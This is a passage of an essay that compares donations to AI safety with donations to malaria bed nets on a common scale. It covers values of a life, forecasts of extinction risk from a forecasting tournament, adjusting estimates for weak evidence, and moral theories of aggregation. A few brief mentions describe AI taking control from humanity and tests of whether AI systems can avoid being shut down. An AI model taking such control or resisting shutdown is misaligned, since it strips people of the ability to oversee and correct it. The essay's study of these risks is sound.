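Jones treats extinction as equivalent to the deaths of everyone in the model. Lashkari questions this in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* Someone might think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, because it also ends every culture and family line. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

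Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested the assumption against what the United States spends on asteroid defence. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending had lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that is about 4,100 lives saved in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, because people have fewer years left by the time the risk arrives.

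Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, or may misjudge very small probabilities. Countries can also leave the spending to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Her estimate rests on rough guesses about how much the spending achieved. The estimate is good evidence that governments don't follow their own value-of-life figures when the threat is global, but it doesn't show that they are right not to.

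### The argument over underfunding

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) brought Jones's results to the Effective Altruism Forum in October. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The post estimated global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The multiple depends on what counts as safety spending, and a later forum post estimated American spending at $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

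One commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's calculation uses $10 million per life, so the same money would save far more people through global health. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use standard government values and count their own citizens. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much each dollar would reduce risk, and worried that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could make matters worse.

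The later post replied that nobody can compare the $10 million with the $5,000, because they are not in the same units. This is right in substance, although both figures are in dollars per expected death averted. One is the most that a person would pay and the other is a price. Comparing them is like comparing what a thirsty person would pay for water with what a shop charges for bread. To choose between AI safety and nets, a donor has to compare $5,000 with the *cost* of saving a life through AI safety. Two of the earlier examples show how this works:

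| | $1 billion removes 1% of a 1% risk | $1 billion removes 0.1% of a 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting the risk by one in a million | $10 million | $260 million |
| Cost per life, counting everyone alive | $1,250 | $33,000 |
| Cost per life, counting only Americans | $30,000 | $800,000 |
| Worth it to the US at $10 million per life? | Yes | Yes |
| Cheaper per life than nets at $5,000? | Yes | No |

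In the second example, the American government should pay for the work, and a donor who wants to save as many people as possible should buy nets. The government's limit of $10 million per American life equals about $410,000 per life worldwide. Any AI safety project that costs between $5,000 and $410,000 per life is therefore worth funding for the government but not for the donor.

The two tests differ because the money has different alternative uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that growth models of existential risk weigh safety against consumption. A finance ministry can use such a model to decide whether its citizens would be better off consuming less in exchange for a smaller chance of dying. It still needs an estimate of what the spending achieves, and it has to want to do the calculation. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider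 health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the EPA was preparing to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits.

A donor who has set money aside for charity is choosing between ways of helping others, so the value Americans place on their own safety doesn't affect the choice. The later forum post reached the same result by adding foreign aid to Jones's model. A country with a modest concern for foreigners should spend more on AI safety than a selfish one, but a highly altruistic donor should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply. Such a donor still needs a value of a statistical life to compare averting a death with raising someone's income, but the relevant figure is closer to the $41,000 from Kenya and Ghana than to the American $10 million.

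## What does the common scale make visible?

Donors who go by judgement instead of arithmetic are still guessing at quantities, though the many guesses in the estimates make that a reasonable choice. When researchers have asked people to state their guesses, the answers have been far from what specialists believe.

### How much better is the best charity?

Schubert and Caviola's *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024) draws on a survey they published with four colleagues in 2020. The researchers described two charities that help the world's poorest people, one with the highest cost-effectiveness and one with average cost-effectiveness, and asked how many times more lives the better charity saves with the same money.

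| Respondents | Number | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 168 | 1.5 to 2, depending on the wording |
| Students in Oxford | 200 | 2 |
| Effective altruists | 861 | 50 |
| Experts on global poverty and charity evaluation | 45 | 100 |

The median American also thought the best charity could save a life for $100, about a fortieth of what GiveWell expects to spend per death averted in its largest grant for bed nets.

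The Happier Lives Institute (2025), which ranks charities by the happiness they create per dollar, put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,999 Americans in April 2025. It asked about happiness instead of lives, and about all charities, not only those for the very poor. The median answer was 3. The institute also cites a poll of 1,059 Australians, whose typical answer for global health programmes was 1.44.

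The public's low guesses are therefore well established. The experts' figure of 100 is less certain, because the team found some experts by asking others to name them, and a quarter of the 45 experts answered 14 or less. But three-quarters of the public answered 4 or less, so even the lower expert answers are well above most of the public's.

Learning the ratio doesn't reliably change what people give. *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* describes an experiment in which 515 people divided $100 between two real charities. Those who read that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective gave it $65 on average, and those who read that it was 100 times as effective gave it $70, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, the ratio affected giving only when people also read that most others guess 1.5. In that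 case, the better charity received $42.50 at a ratio of 1.5 and $63.70 at a ratio of 100.

None of these surveys asked about AI safety. They are good evidence that people underestimate differences between charities with the same aim, but only indirect evidence that people misjudge differences between causes.

### People who cannot lobby

Neither a child in Ituri nor someone who might die in an AI catastrophe in 2070 can write to a foundation in California. Schubert and Caviola argue that people mainly help those who are close to them in space and time, and trace this to feelings that evolved for cooperation in small groups. Most people also favour causes they find personally meaningful, even after learning that other causes are more effective.

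Counting lives gives distant people the same weight as anyone else. In 2022, forecasters estimated a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, which is a fairly sceptical forecast. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 30 million expected deaths, or about 390,000 a year if spread evenly from 2022 to 2100. This is more than half the number of malaria deaths that the WHO estimated for 2010, which might surprise someone who thought AI risk was too remote to mention alongside malaria.

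The average does not show the 99.62% chance that AI does not cause extinction. The size of a problem also doesn't measure how much a dollar would reduce it. Distant people get this weight only if the analyst includes them, so a model that stops after 100 years leaves out most future people.

### The exchange rate inside a budget

Donors who refuse to compare the two causes still have to decide how much to give each, and that decision can imply an exchange rate between them. Suppose a donor gives $800,000 to a bed net campaign that averts a death for every $4,100, and $200,000 to an AI safety project. If the donor considers this the best division, they must believe that moving $10,000 in either direction would do no more good. Since $10,000 spent on nets averts about 2.4 deaths, the donor must think the last $10,000 of AI safety work is worth about 2.4 averted deaths.

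What this says about the value of a life depends on how much the donor believes the project achieves:

| Believed cost per present life, AI safety | Expected lives saved by the last $10,000 | Deaths averted by nets that count as much as one of those lives |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | 8 | 0.3 |
| $12,500 | 0.8 | 3 |
| $33,000 | 0.3 | 8 |

A donor who believes the $33,000 figure and still funds work on AI risk is valuing one life saved from extinction as much as eight saved from malaria. There may be a good reason, such as concern for future generations. A donor who believes the $1,250 figure but buys nets is giving up many expected lives, perhaps because the estimate seems untrustworthy. Writing down the rate lets other people ask whether the reason supports a factor of eight rather than two or fifty.

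The table would be the same for a donor who gave $500,000 to each cause, since a million dollars is probably too little to change what the next dollar achieves in either field. In that case, one cause is almost certainly better by the donor's own standards, and a donor who only wanted to save lives would give it everything. People who split their money often have another motive, such as fairness. In the first of the two experiments above, people gave about $30 of their $100 to a charity they believed to be a hundred times worse. A donor with such a motive has not really set an exchange rate, but the calculation still shows how many more lives the money could have saved. At $33,000 per life, the $200,000 saves six expected lives through AI safety and would have saved 49 through nets.

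For a very large funder the proportions matter as well. Suppose a single funder pays for all the work in both fields, and each doubling of a field's budget does a fixed amount of good, D. The good done by one more dollar is then proportional to D divided by the budget. At the best division this is equal in both fields:

D(nets) ÷ $80 million = D(AI safety) ÷ $20 million

A funder who chooses this budget assumes that doubling the money for nets would do four times as much good as doubling the money for AI safety. Staff can use evidence from each field to argue about that assumption, which is harder to do with a bare statement that AI safety should get 20%.

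### Locating a disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in short-range forecasting) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for writing persuasive explanations.

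Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The common scale expresses this disagreement in dollars per life saved. If $1 billion of safety work removes 0.1% of the extinction risk, saving a life costs $33,000 at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but only about $4,200 at the experts' 3%, almost the same as with nets. Two donors who agree about everything else can therefore see that their dispute is entirely about the probability of extinction.

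Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an additional $10,000 among existential risks, an agreement that their probabilities would not suggest. Malaria was not an option, so their answers do not help a donor choose between AI safety and bed nets.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, since they would not face embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

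Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments that could take a week to get a reply. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a 2023 follow-up. It paired 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, with 11 experts concerned about AI, and had them read, write and hold video calls for eight weeks. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

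The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, including outcomes short of extinction, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

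### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
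| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters did worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against what happened over the following 18 months and found the same order, with superforecasters and the public furthest off, AI experts closer, and the leaders of AI companies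 slightly too optimistic.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so their overall record gives donors no reason to prefer the experts' 3%. Experts were too optimistic about green technology, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The participants with the best short-run forecasts also didn't share any particular view about extinction.

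The results weaken one argument for a low figure, that advanced AI is a long way off. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that superforecasters on a newer panel put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100. If it comes, they expect it around 2047, three years earlier than the experts do. Superforecasters who reason as the tournament's did should therefore put the risk somewhat higher than before. At 1%, the same safety work would save a life for $12,500, still three times the cost of saving one with nets.

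### A named guess is still a guess

Critics can fairly object that putting 0.38% into a formula adds no evidence for it. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader noted that the public's risk estimates were a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect was surprising but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. The reader replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold, the cost per life would rise from $33,000 to $33 million.

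The expert median of 3% may partly reflect who signed up and who stayed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

So the objection is right about what a forecast can prove, but it isn't a reason to leave the number out. A donor who never states a probability still relies on one, and has no better evidence for it. If the donor states the figure, other people can at least check it and ask what would change it. A forecaster caught the wrong risk figure in the student's career calculator this way.

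Participants in the 2023 follow-up looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was about tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously, including whether they can avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, so most of the disagreement will probably last longer than many of the budgets that depend on it.

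There is even less evidence about what share of the risk a given effort removes, and Hadshar notes that the tournament's forecasts don't cover tractability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) begins to address this by asking AI models how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute hopes to study the effect of policies in a similar way. The results would still be forecasts, but they would estimate the change in risk that a donor pays for.

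### How rarely anyone makes the comparison

Effective altruists have a reputation for ranking everything, yet few of them work on comparisons between causes. In 2025 researchers at Rethink Priorities estimated how ten organisations in the movement, including GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, used the staff who set priorities. They distinguished three kinds of work:

| Work | Full-time posts | Share |
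|---|---|---|
| Ranking projects within one cause | 198.1 | 89% |
| Ranking whole causes, such as global health and AI risk | 19.5 | 9% |
| Ranking individual projects across causes | 3.95 | 2% |

Comparing a particular net campaign with a particular AI safety project belongs in the bottom row. Rethink Priorities accounted for 3.3 of those posts, so it had an interest in concluding that the movement may be badly misallocating its effort. The count of work within causes is also generous, since it includes 45 of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers and all 32 posts at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy. Leaving both out raises the share for projects across causes to only about 3%, so the broad result holds.

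The imbalance has practical reasons. Researchers within global health can use trials and a shared unit such as the DALY, whereas a small change in moral assumptions can reverse a ranking across causes. A funder also divides its budget between causes much less often than it evaluates a grant, so comparing causes may require fewer people. But the researchers warn that specialists can spend years finding the best project in a cause without asking whether the money would do more good in another cause.

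## What does the common scale leave out?

An analyst who compares a bed net campaign with an AI safety project by expected lives saved has to leave out some things that donors care about. A better model could include some of them, but others could not be expressed as a single number.

### The quality of the evidence

GiveWell can check much of its estimate of $4,100 per death averted against data, whereas the $1,250 per life in the earlier AI safety example rests on two assumptions. The two figures look equally reliable when both are given in dollars per life, and a donor who picks the lower one will choose AI safety.

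In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that it is a mistake to compare a rough estimate with a firmer one at face value, even if the rough one is as likely to be too low as too high. He compared a restaurant that has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adjusts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66 stars to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

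Karnofsky proposed a similar correction for charities, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The donor begins with a prior, an expectation about how much good such projects usually do, and moves from it towards the new estimate. If the uncertainty about both follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the result is:

adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

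w = (spread of prior)² ÷ [(spread of prior)² + (spread of error)²]

The spreads are standard deviations. A precise estimate has a w close to 1, and the donor can take it almost literally. A very rough one has a w close to 0. Suppose a donor expects a million dollars to save 100 lives, with a spread of 100. The spreads here are invented, and the estimates match $4,100 and $1,250 per life:

| | Estimated lives | Spread of error | w | Adjusted lives |
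|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 240 | 50 | 0.8 | 212 |
| AI safety | 800 | 800 | 0.015 | 111 |

The estimate for AI safety was more than three times as high as the one for nets, but after the adjustment it is only about half as high.

The correction shrinks claims most when they are enormous and have little evidence behind them. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X has an error of about X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common habit of assuming that a claim has a 99.99% chance of being wrong and multiplying it by the remaining 0.01%. However cautious that seems, the result is X ÷ 10,000, which still grows without limit as the claim grows.

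Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded the giving group Giving What We Can, agreed that donors need priors but objected that normal and log-normal curves are wrong for such extreme cases. A log-normal curve is a bell curve for multiples instead of amounts. The shape of the curve can decide the ranking even in ordinary cases. Suppose a donor expects 100 lives, within a factor of 3.2, and trusts the estimates for nets and AI safety to within factors of 1.6 and ten. On log-normal curves, the median adjusted estimate is about 210 lives for nets and 150 for AI safety. But the averages are about 230 and 260, because a small chance of a very large success pulls up the average for AI safety. A donor who goes by the average could therefore make the whole adjustment and still prefer AI safety.

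Picking the best of many estimates makes the problem worse, since the highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error. If ten projects are equally good and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.6, the best-looking project will seem about twice as good as it is. If they are off by a factor of ten, it will seem about 35 times as good. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, warns effective altruists about it because they have considered many causes and are often very unsure how much each one matters.

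GiveWell tries to guard against the curse by discounting weak evidence in its models. GiveWell explained in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) that it counts only 13% of the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income, because no other study has replicated the result. It counts 74% of the measured effect for vitamin A supplements and nearly all of it for seasonal malaria medicine. GiveWell sets these discounts by judgement, and it admits that it can't tell whether they make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values.

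A better model can therefore restore part of what the scale loses, though less for AI safety. GiveWell's researchers could doubt the deworming result partly because the children had gained so little extra schooling. Researchers have no similar check on a claim that research removes 1% of extinction risk. Even when the discount is perfect, reporting only the final score hides how strong the evidence was. Two projects might both score 150 lives, one based on a dozen trials and the other on a heavily discounted guess. A donor has much more to gain from investigating the second before giving, but cannot know that unless the score comes with a range or a grade of evidence.

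### Harms that kill nobody

*Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a future in which an AI system takes control from humanity but keeps our species alive, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Preventing that future would add nothing to a strict count of deaths averted.

Other AI harms build up slowly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt event ends or permanently cripples humanity, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. In her example, by 2040 AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and countries that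 no longer trust each other go to war.

Critics might reply that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. That example is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that they can be permanent, since the world recovered from the worst of the pandemic.

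The usual formula could still include an accumulative catastrophe in the total probability, but it is hard to say how much any one project reduces that probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that society collapses only if its power grid, financial system and public institutions all fail, and that each has an independent 10% chance of failing. The total risk is 0.1%, and a project that halves the grid's chance of failing removes 0.05 percentage points. If the other two have already weakened to a 50% chance of failure each, the same project removes 1.25 points, 25 times as much. An analyst would need a model of the whole system to score the project, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop such models.

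Decisive and accumulative risks also require different work. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A donor whose formula includes only sudden extinction would have little reason to fund such a network.

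Discrimination, surveillance and wrongful decisions matter even if they never lead to collapse. Much of what researchers call AI safety also has no direct connection with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. Their search ended in November 2023 and mostly left out papers without peer review, so it underrepresents work from AI companies and online forums. Even so, a donor who scores "AI safety" only by extinction risk leaves out part of the field.

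*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how a wider model might work for people who care about the long-term future. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

existential impact = change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future without the action

trajectory impact = chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action × change in the value of the future

One of its examples is a strong world government that cuts this century's risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to zero. The government also concentrates power and reduces diversity, which makes every later period 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the government does more harm than good. If we counted only present lives, it would appear to save 80 million.

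This model brings concentrated power and damaged institutions back into the calculation, but it no longer measures outcomes in lives. Someone has to decide how much worse the world government makes the future. The model uses 5%, but at 0.5% the world government would come out ahead. Discrimination and surveillance could be added in the same way, each with its own weight, as income is in GiveWell's model.

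### Who gets help, and who owes it

A donor might have to choose between lifting 100 literate men in a city out of poverty and lifting 60 widows and disabled people in the countryside out of poverty for the same money. The numbers are invented, but the choice comes from Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, which examines complaints from aid workers and activists. The poorest people are often ill, isolated or short of skills, so helping them costs more. A donor who always seeks the largest total gain will keep choosing the men and passing over the poorest.

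Some effective altruists would accept this result, or say that fairness is a duty of governments, not private donors. Gabriel thinks people who give either reply are too confident that morality is only about producing the best outcomes. He suggests letting donors who care more about the worst-off apply their own weights. If each person in the second group counts double, 60 becomes 120 and the ranking reverses.

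Gabriel was writing about global poverty, but the same weights can apply to the comparison with AI safety. Most of the people AI safety would protect are better off than families in Ituri. If AI safety saves a life for $1,250 and nets save one for $4,100, nets are the better choice only if the donor counts a life in Ituri more than 3.3 times as heavily as the average life AI safety saves. Equality may instead favor AI safety. In another of Gabriel's cases, a donor can divide money between two villages or do slightly more good by spending it all on one, and many people think dividing it is fairer. Lowering the risk of extinction benefits everyone alive, while a net campaign benefits one province.

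Rights are harder to add back to the scale through weights. Gabriel describes a country where dangerous factories lift many people out of poverty and kill some of their workers. Whatever finite weight an analyst puts on those deaths, a large enough rise in other people's incomes will outweigh them. Someone who believes the workers have a right to safe conditions rejects that trade altogether. Gabriel therefore proposes that recommended programmes receive a rights audit as well as a score.

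He also discusses quantification bias, the charge that effective altruists neglect in practice some things they value in principle, because their metric doesn't include them. Suppose a country can spend its whole HIV budget on condoms, or 90% on condoms and 10% on drugs for people who already have the virus. The first plan saves more lives. Yet most governments and affected populations have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated, perhaps partly because people live better when they can hope for treatment. An analyst could add a value for hope to the metric, as GiveWell does for higher incomes.

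A common scale that counts the lives a project saves leaves out who caused the danger. Companies that build advanced AI contribute to the risk, so it is reasonable to think they owe more towards reducing it than people who played no part in creating it. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* gives a good reason to think such duties can be outweighed. In its example, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger from a slow and agonising death. Although he owes Ann the repair, he should save the stranger.

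The example also suggests why a shared ranking can't include the debt. Bill has some obligation to repair the window and a passer-by has almost none, so the repair's priority depends on who is choosing. An essay in The New Atlantis makes a similar point about friendship, that what people owe a friend depends on their relationship as well as the friend's needs. An analyst could draw up a separate ranking for each donor, but then a project would no longer have a single rank that everyone could look up.

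### What recipients want

In another of Gabriel's cases, villagers need a water system to protect them from parasites. A donor can pay contractors to build a good one or help the villagers build their own, which will probably work less well. The contractors' system would score higher if both were measured on the day of completion. But the villagers may look after their own system better, learn skills they can use again, and value having decided for themselves.

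A longer evaluation can capture some of this. If the contractors' system serves 1,000 people for 8 years and the villagers' serves 900 people for 12, the second provides 10,800 person-years of clean water and the first 8,000. The analyst can also ask the villagers how much they value taking part and add that as another benefit. GiveWell's weights already partly reflect surveys in Ghana and Kenya, but those surveys asked people to choose between outcomes, not whether they wanted to make the decision themselves.

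If the villagers are entitled to decide, no score for the contractors' system would justify overruling them. Adding a value for participation would not solve this, because the analyst would still weigh it. AI safety raises the same problem on a larger scale. People disagree about how much delay in new medicines they would accept for a lower risk of catastrophe, and a donor who pays for more caution chooses for all of them. Pollsters could ask people alive today what they would accept, but could not ask future generations.

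### A prevented death or a small change in everyone's odds

GiveWell's $9.6 million net grant for Ituri lowers the chance of dying by about 0.8 percentage points for each child who would otherwise have gone without a net. At $1,250 per life, the same money spent on AI safety would lower everyone's chance of dying by about one in a million:

| | People who benefit | Fall in each person's risk | Expected lives saved |
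|---|---|---|---|
| Nets in Ituri | 300,000 | 1 in 120 | 2,500 |
| AI safety | 8 billion | 1 in a million | 7,700 |

AI safety saves about three times as many expected lives as nets, but this total leaves out how much each person gains. Each child gains more than 8,000 times as much from a net as each person gains from AI safety.

Contractualism, a moral theory that Rethink Priorities takes mainly from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives that difference great importance. It holds that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects. In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and stopping them would interrupt a World Cup match for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should help the technician however many million people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. Rethink Priorities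 applies the same comparison to charity. A child in a malarial area has a much stronger claim to a net than anyone has to a tiny cut in extinction risk, and the weaker claims don't add up to outweigh the child's, however many people have them.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would be the better choice if the risk were high enough and a donor could reduce it by enough. On the figures above, spending $9.6 million would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points for each person to gain as much as a child in Ituri. That is about 8,000 times the reduction the example assumes.

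But the argument also applies to nets. Nobody can say in advance which children a net campaign will save, so they are statistical lives too. Suppose the $9.6 million could instead rescue one trapped miner who would otherwise certainly die. The miner's claim is about 120 times as strong as any one child's. Rethink Priorities thinks that a person with a 50% risk of death probably takes priority over 200 people with a 1% risk each, even though that person's risk is only 50 times as high as each of theirs. By that reasoning, the donor should save the miner and let 2,500 children die.

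Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, objects to this "ex ante" approach, which judges each claim by the person's chances before anyone knows the outcome. In one case, a donor can save either one known Californian or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has a one in 10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante approach favours the Californian, a verdict Francis considers plainly false.

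An alternative is the "ex post" approach, which treats a group in which someone is certain to die much like a group with a known victim. Thousands of children in Ituri would almost certainly die without nets, so their claims are strong even though nobody knows which children they are. Many versions give little weight to a disaster that probably won't happen. The approach therefore seems to fit the intuitions of someone who prefers nets to AI safety but would not abandon nets to save one miner.

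The weakness of the ex post approach is that it can forbid things that are in everyone's interest. If 100 million children are vaccinated against a serious but non-fatal disease, and the vaccine has a one in a million chance of killing each child, about 100 will die. The ex post approach therefore appears to rule the vaccine out, although every parent has good reason to accept it. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive.

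Another of Francis's cases closely resembles the choice between nets and AI safety. A hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. The standard ex ante and ex post approaches both favour saving the Texans. Francis favours saving the New Yorkers, because even a small risk of death, unlike a headache, deserves to count against a certain death. We can then discount each New Yorker's claim by its probability and add up the claims, which gives 800 expected deaths against 100. If Francis is right, expected lives saved is a fair measure when the harm on both sides is death.

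Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* offers a way to give identified people priority within a single score. It proposes that raising someone's chance of survival usually matters more when that chance is low. Suppose a mine owner can either rescue a trapped miner or raise 100 other miners' chances of survival by one percentage point each. Both options save one expected life. If the moral value of a chance is its square root, taking the trapped miner from zero to certain survival is worth 1, while taking the other 100 miners from 90% to 91% is worth 0.53 in total.

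This adjustment explains why many people would rescue the trapped miner, but it barely changes the comparison between nets and AI safety. A Congolese child has about a 92% chance of reaching the age of five, and on a 1% estimate of AI risk everyone has a 99% chance of escaping extinction. Under the square-root rule, a small increase in survival is worth only about 4% more for the child than for someone facing only the AI risk. The donor would need a much steeper rule to outweigh a threefold difference in expected lives.

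The dispute remains open, and a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites the bioethicist Norman Daniels's view that reasonable people can disagree about it. But some positions in it can't be turned into a score at all. Many philosophers accept partial aggregation, on which enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Applied to chances, it might mean that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. Consider three options:

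| Option | People helped | Fall in each person's risk of death | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 points | 1 |
| B | 100 | 20 points | 20 |
| C | 100,000 | 3 points | 3,000 |

B beats A, because a 20-point claim is strong enough to count against certain death and there are many of them. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a 3-point claim is too weak to count against certain death. Francis acknowledges that partial aggregation produces circles of this kind, and some people will see this as a reason to reject the view. Anyone who accepts partial aggregation has to compare options in pairs, since a score that put C above B and B above A would also put C above A.

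## Can the two causes be put on one scale at all?

People who accept partial aggregation can still compare options two at a time, but some philosophers doubt that even this is always possible. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit can measure them. Two options are incomparable if no ranking of them is true, not even that they are equally good.

The side and the diagonal of a square illustrate the difference. The ancient Greeks had no irrational numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains, so they could not state exactly how much longer the diagonal was, but they could see that it was longer. In the same way, a donor who is sure that nets are better than AI safety, without knowing how much better, can still decide where to send a donation. A funder with a large budget to divide usually needs to know how much better. (Philosophers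 don't use these words consistently. As Ruth Chang notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), they have applied "incommensurable" to "a jumble of loosely related ideas".)

A comparison also has to be made in some respect. If we compare expected deaths averted among people now alive, bed nets and AI safety share a unit, and the only difficulty is that nobody knows the AI figure. The philosophical problem arises when a donor asks which does more good overall, because future generations, fairness and the interests of animals may all bear on the answer. Even then, the existence of several values doesn't prove that they lack a common measure, and *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* treats these as separate claims.

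### One more child

The best-known argument that some options have no ranking comes from Joseph Raz, whose account of friendship Espeland used to explain the Yavapai's refusal to sell. Raz imagines someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concludes that neither career is better and that they aren't equal.

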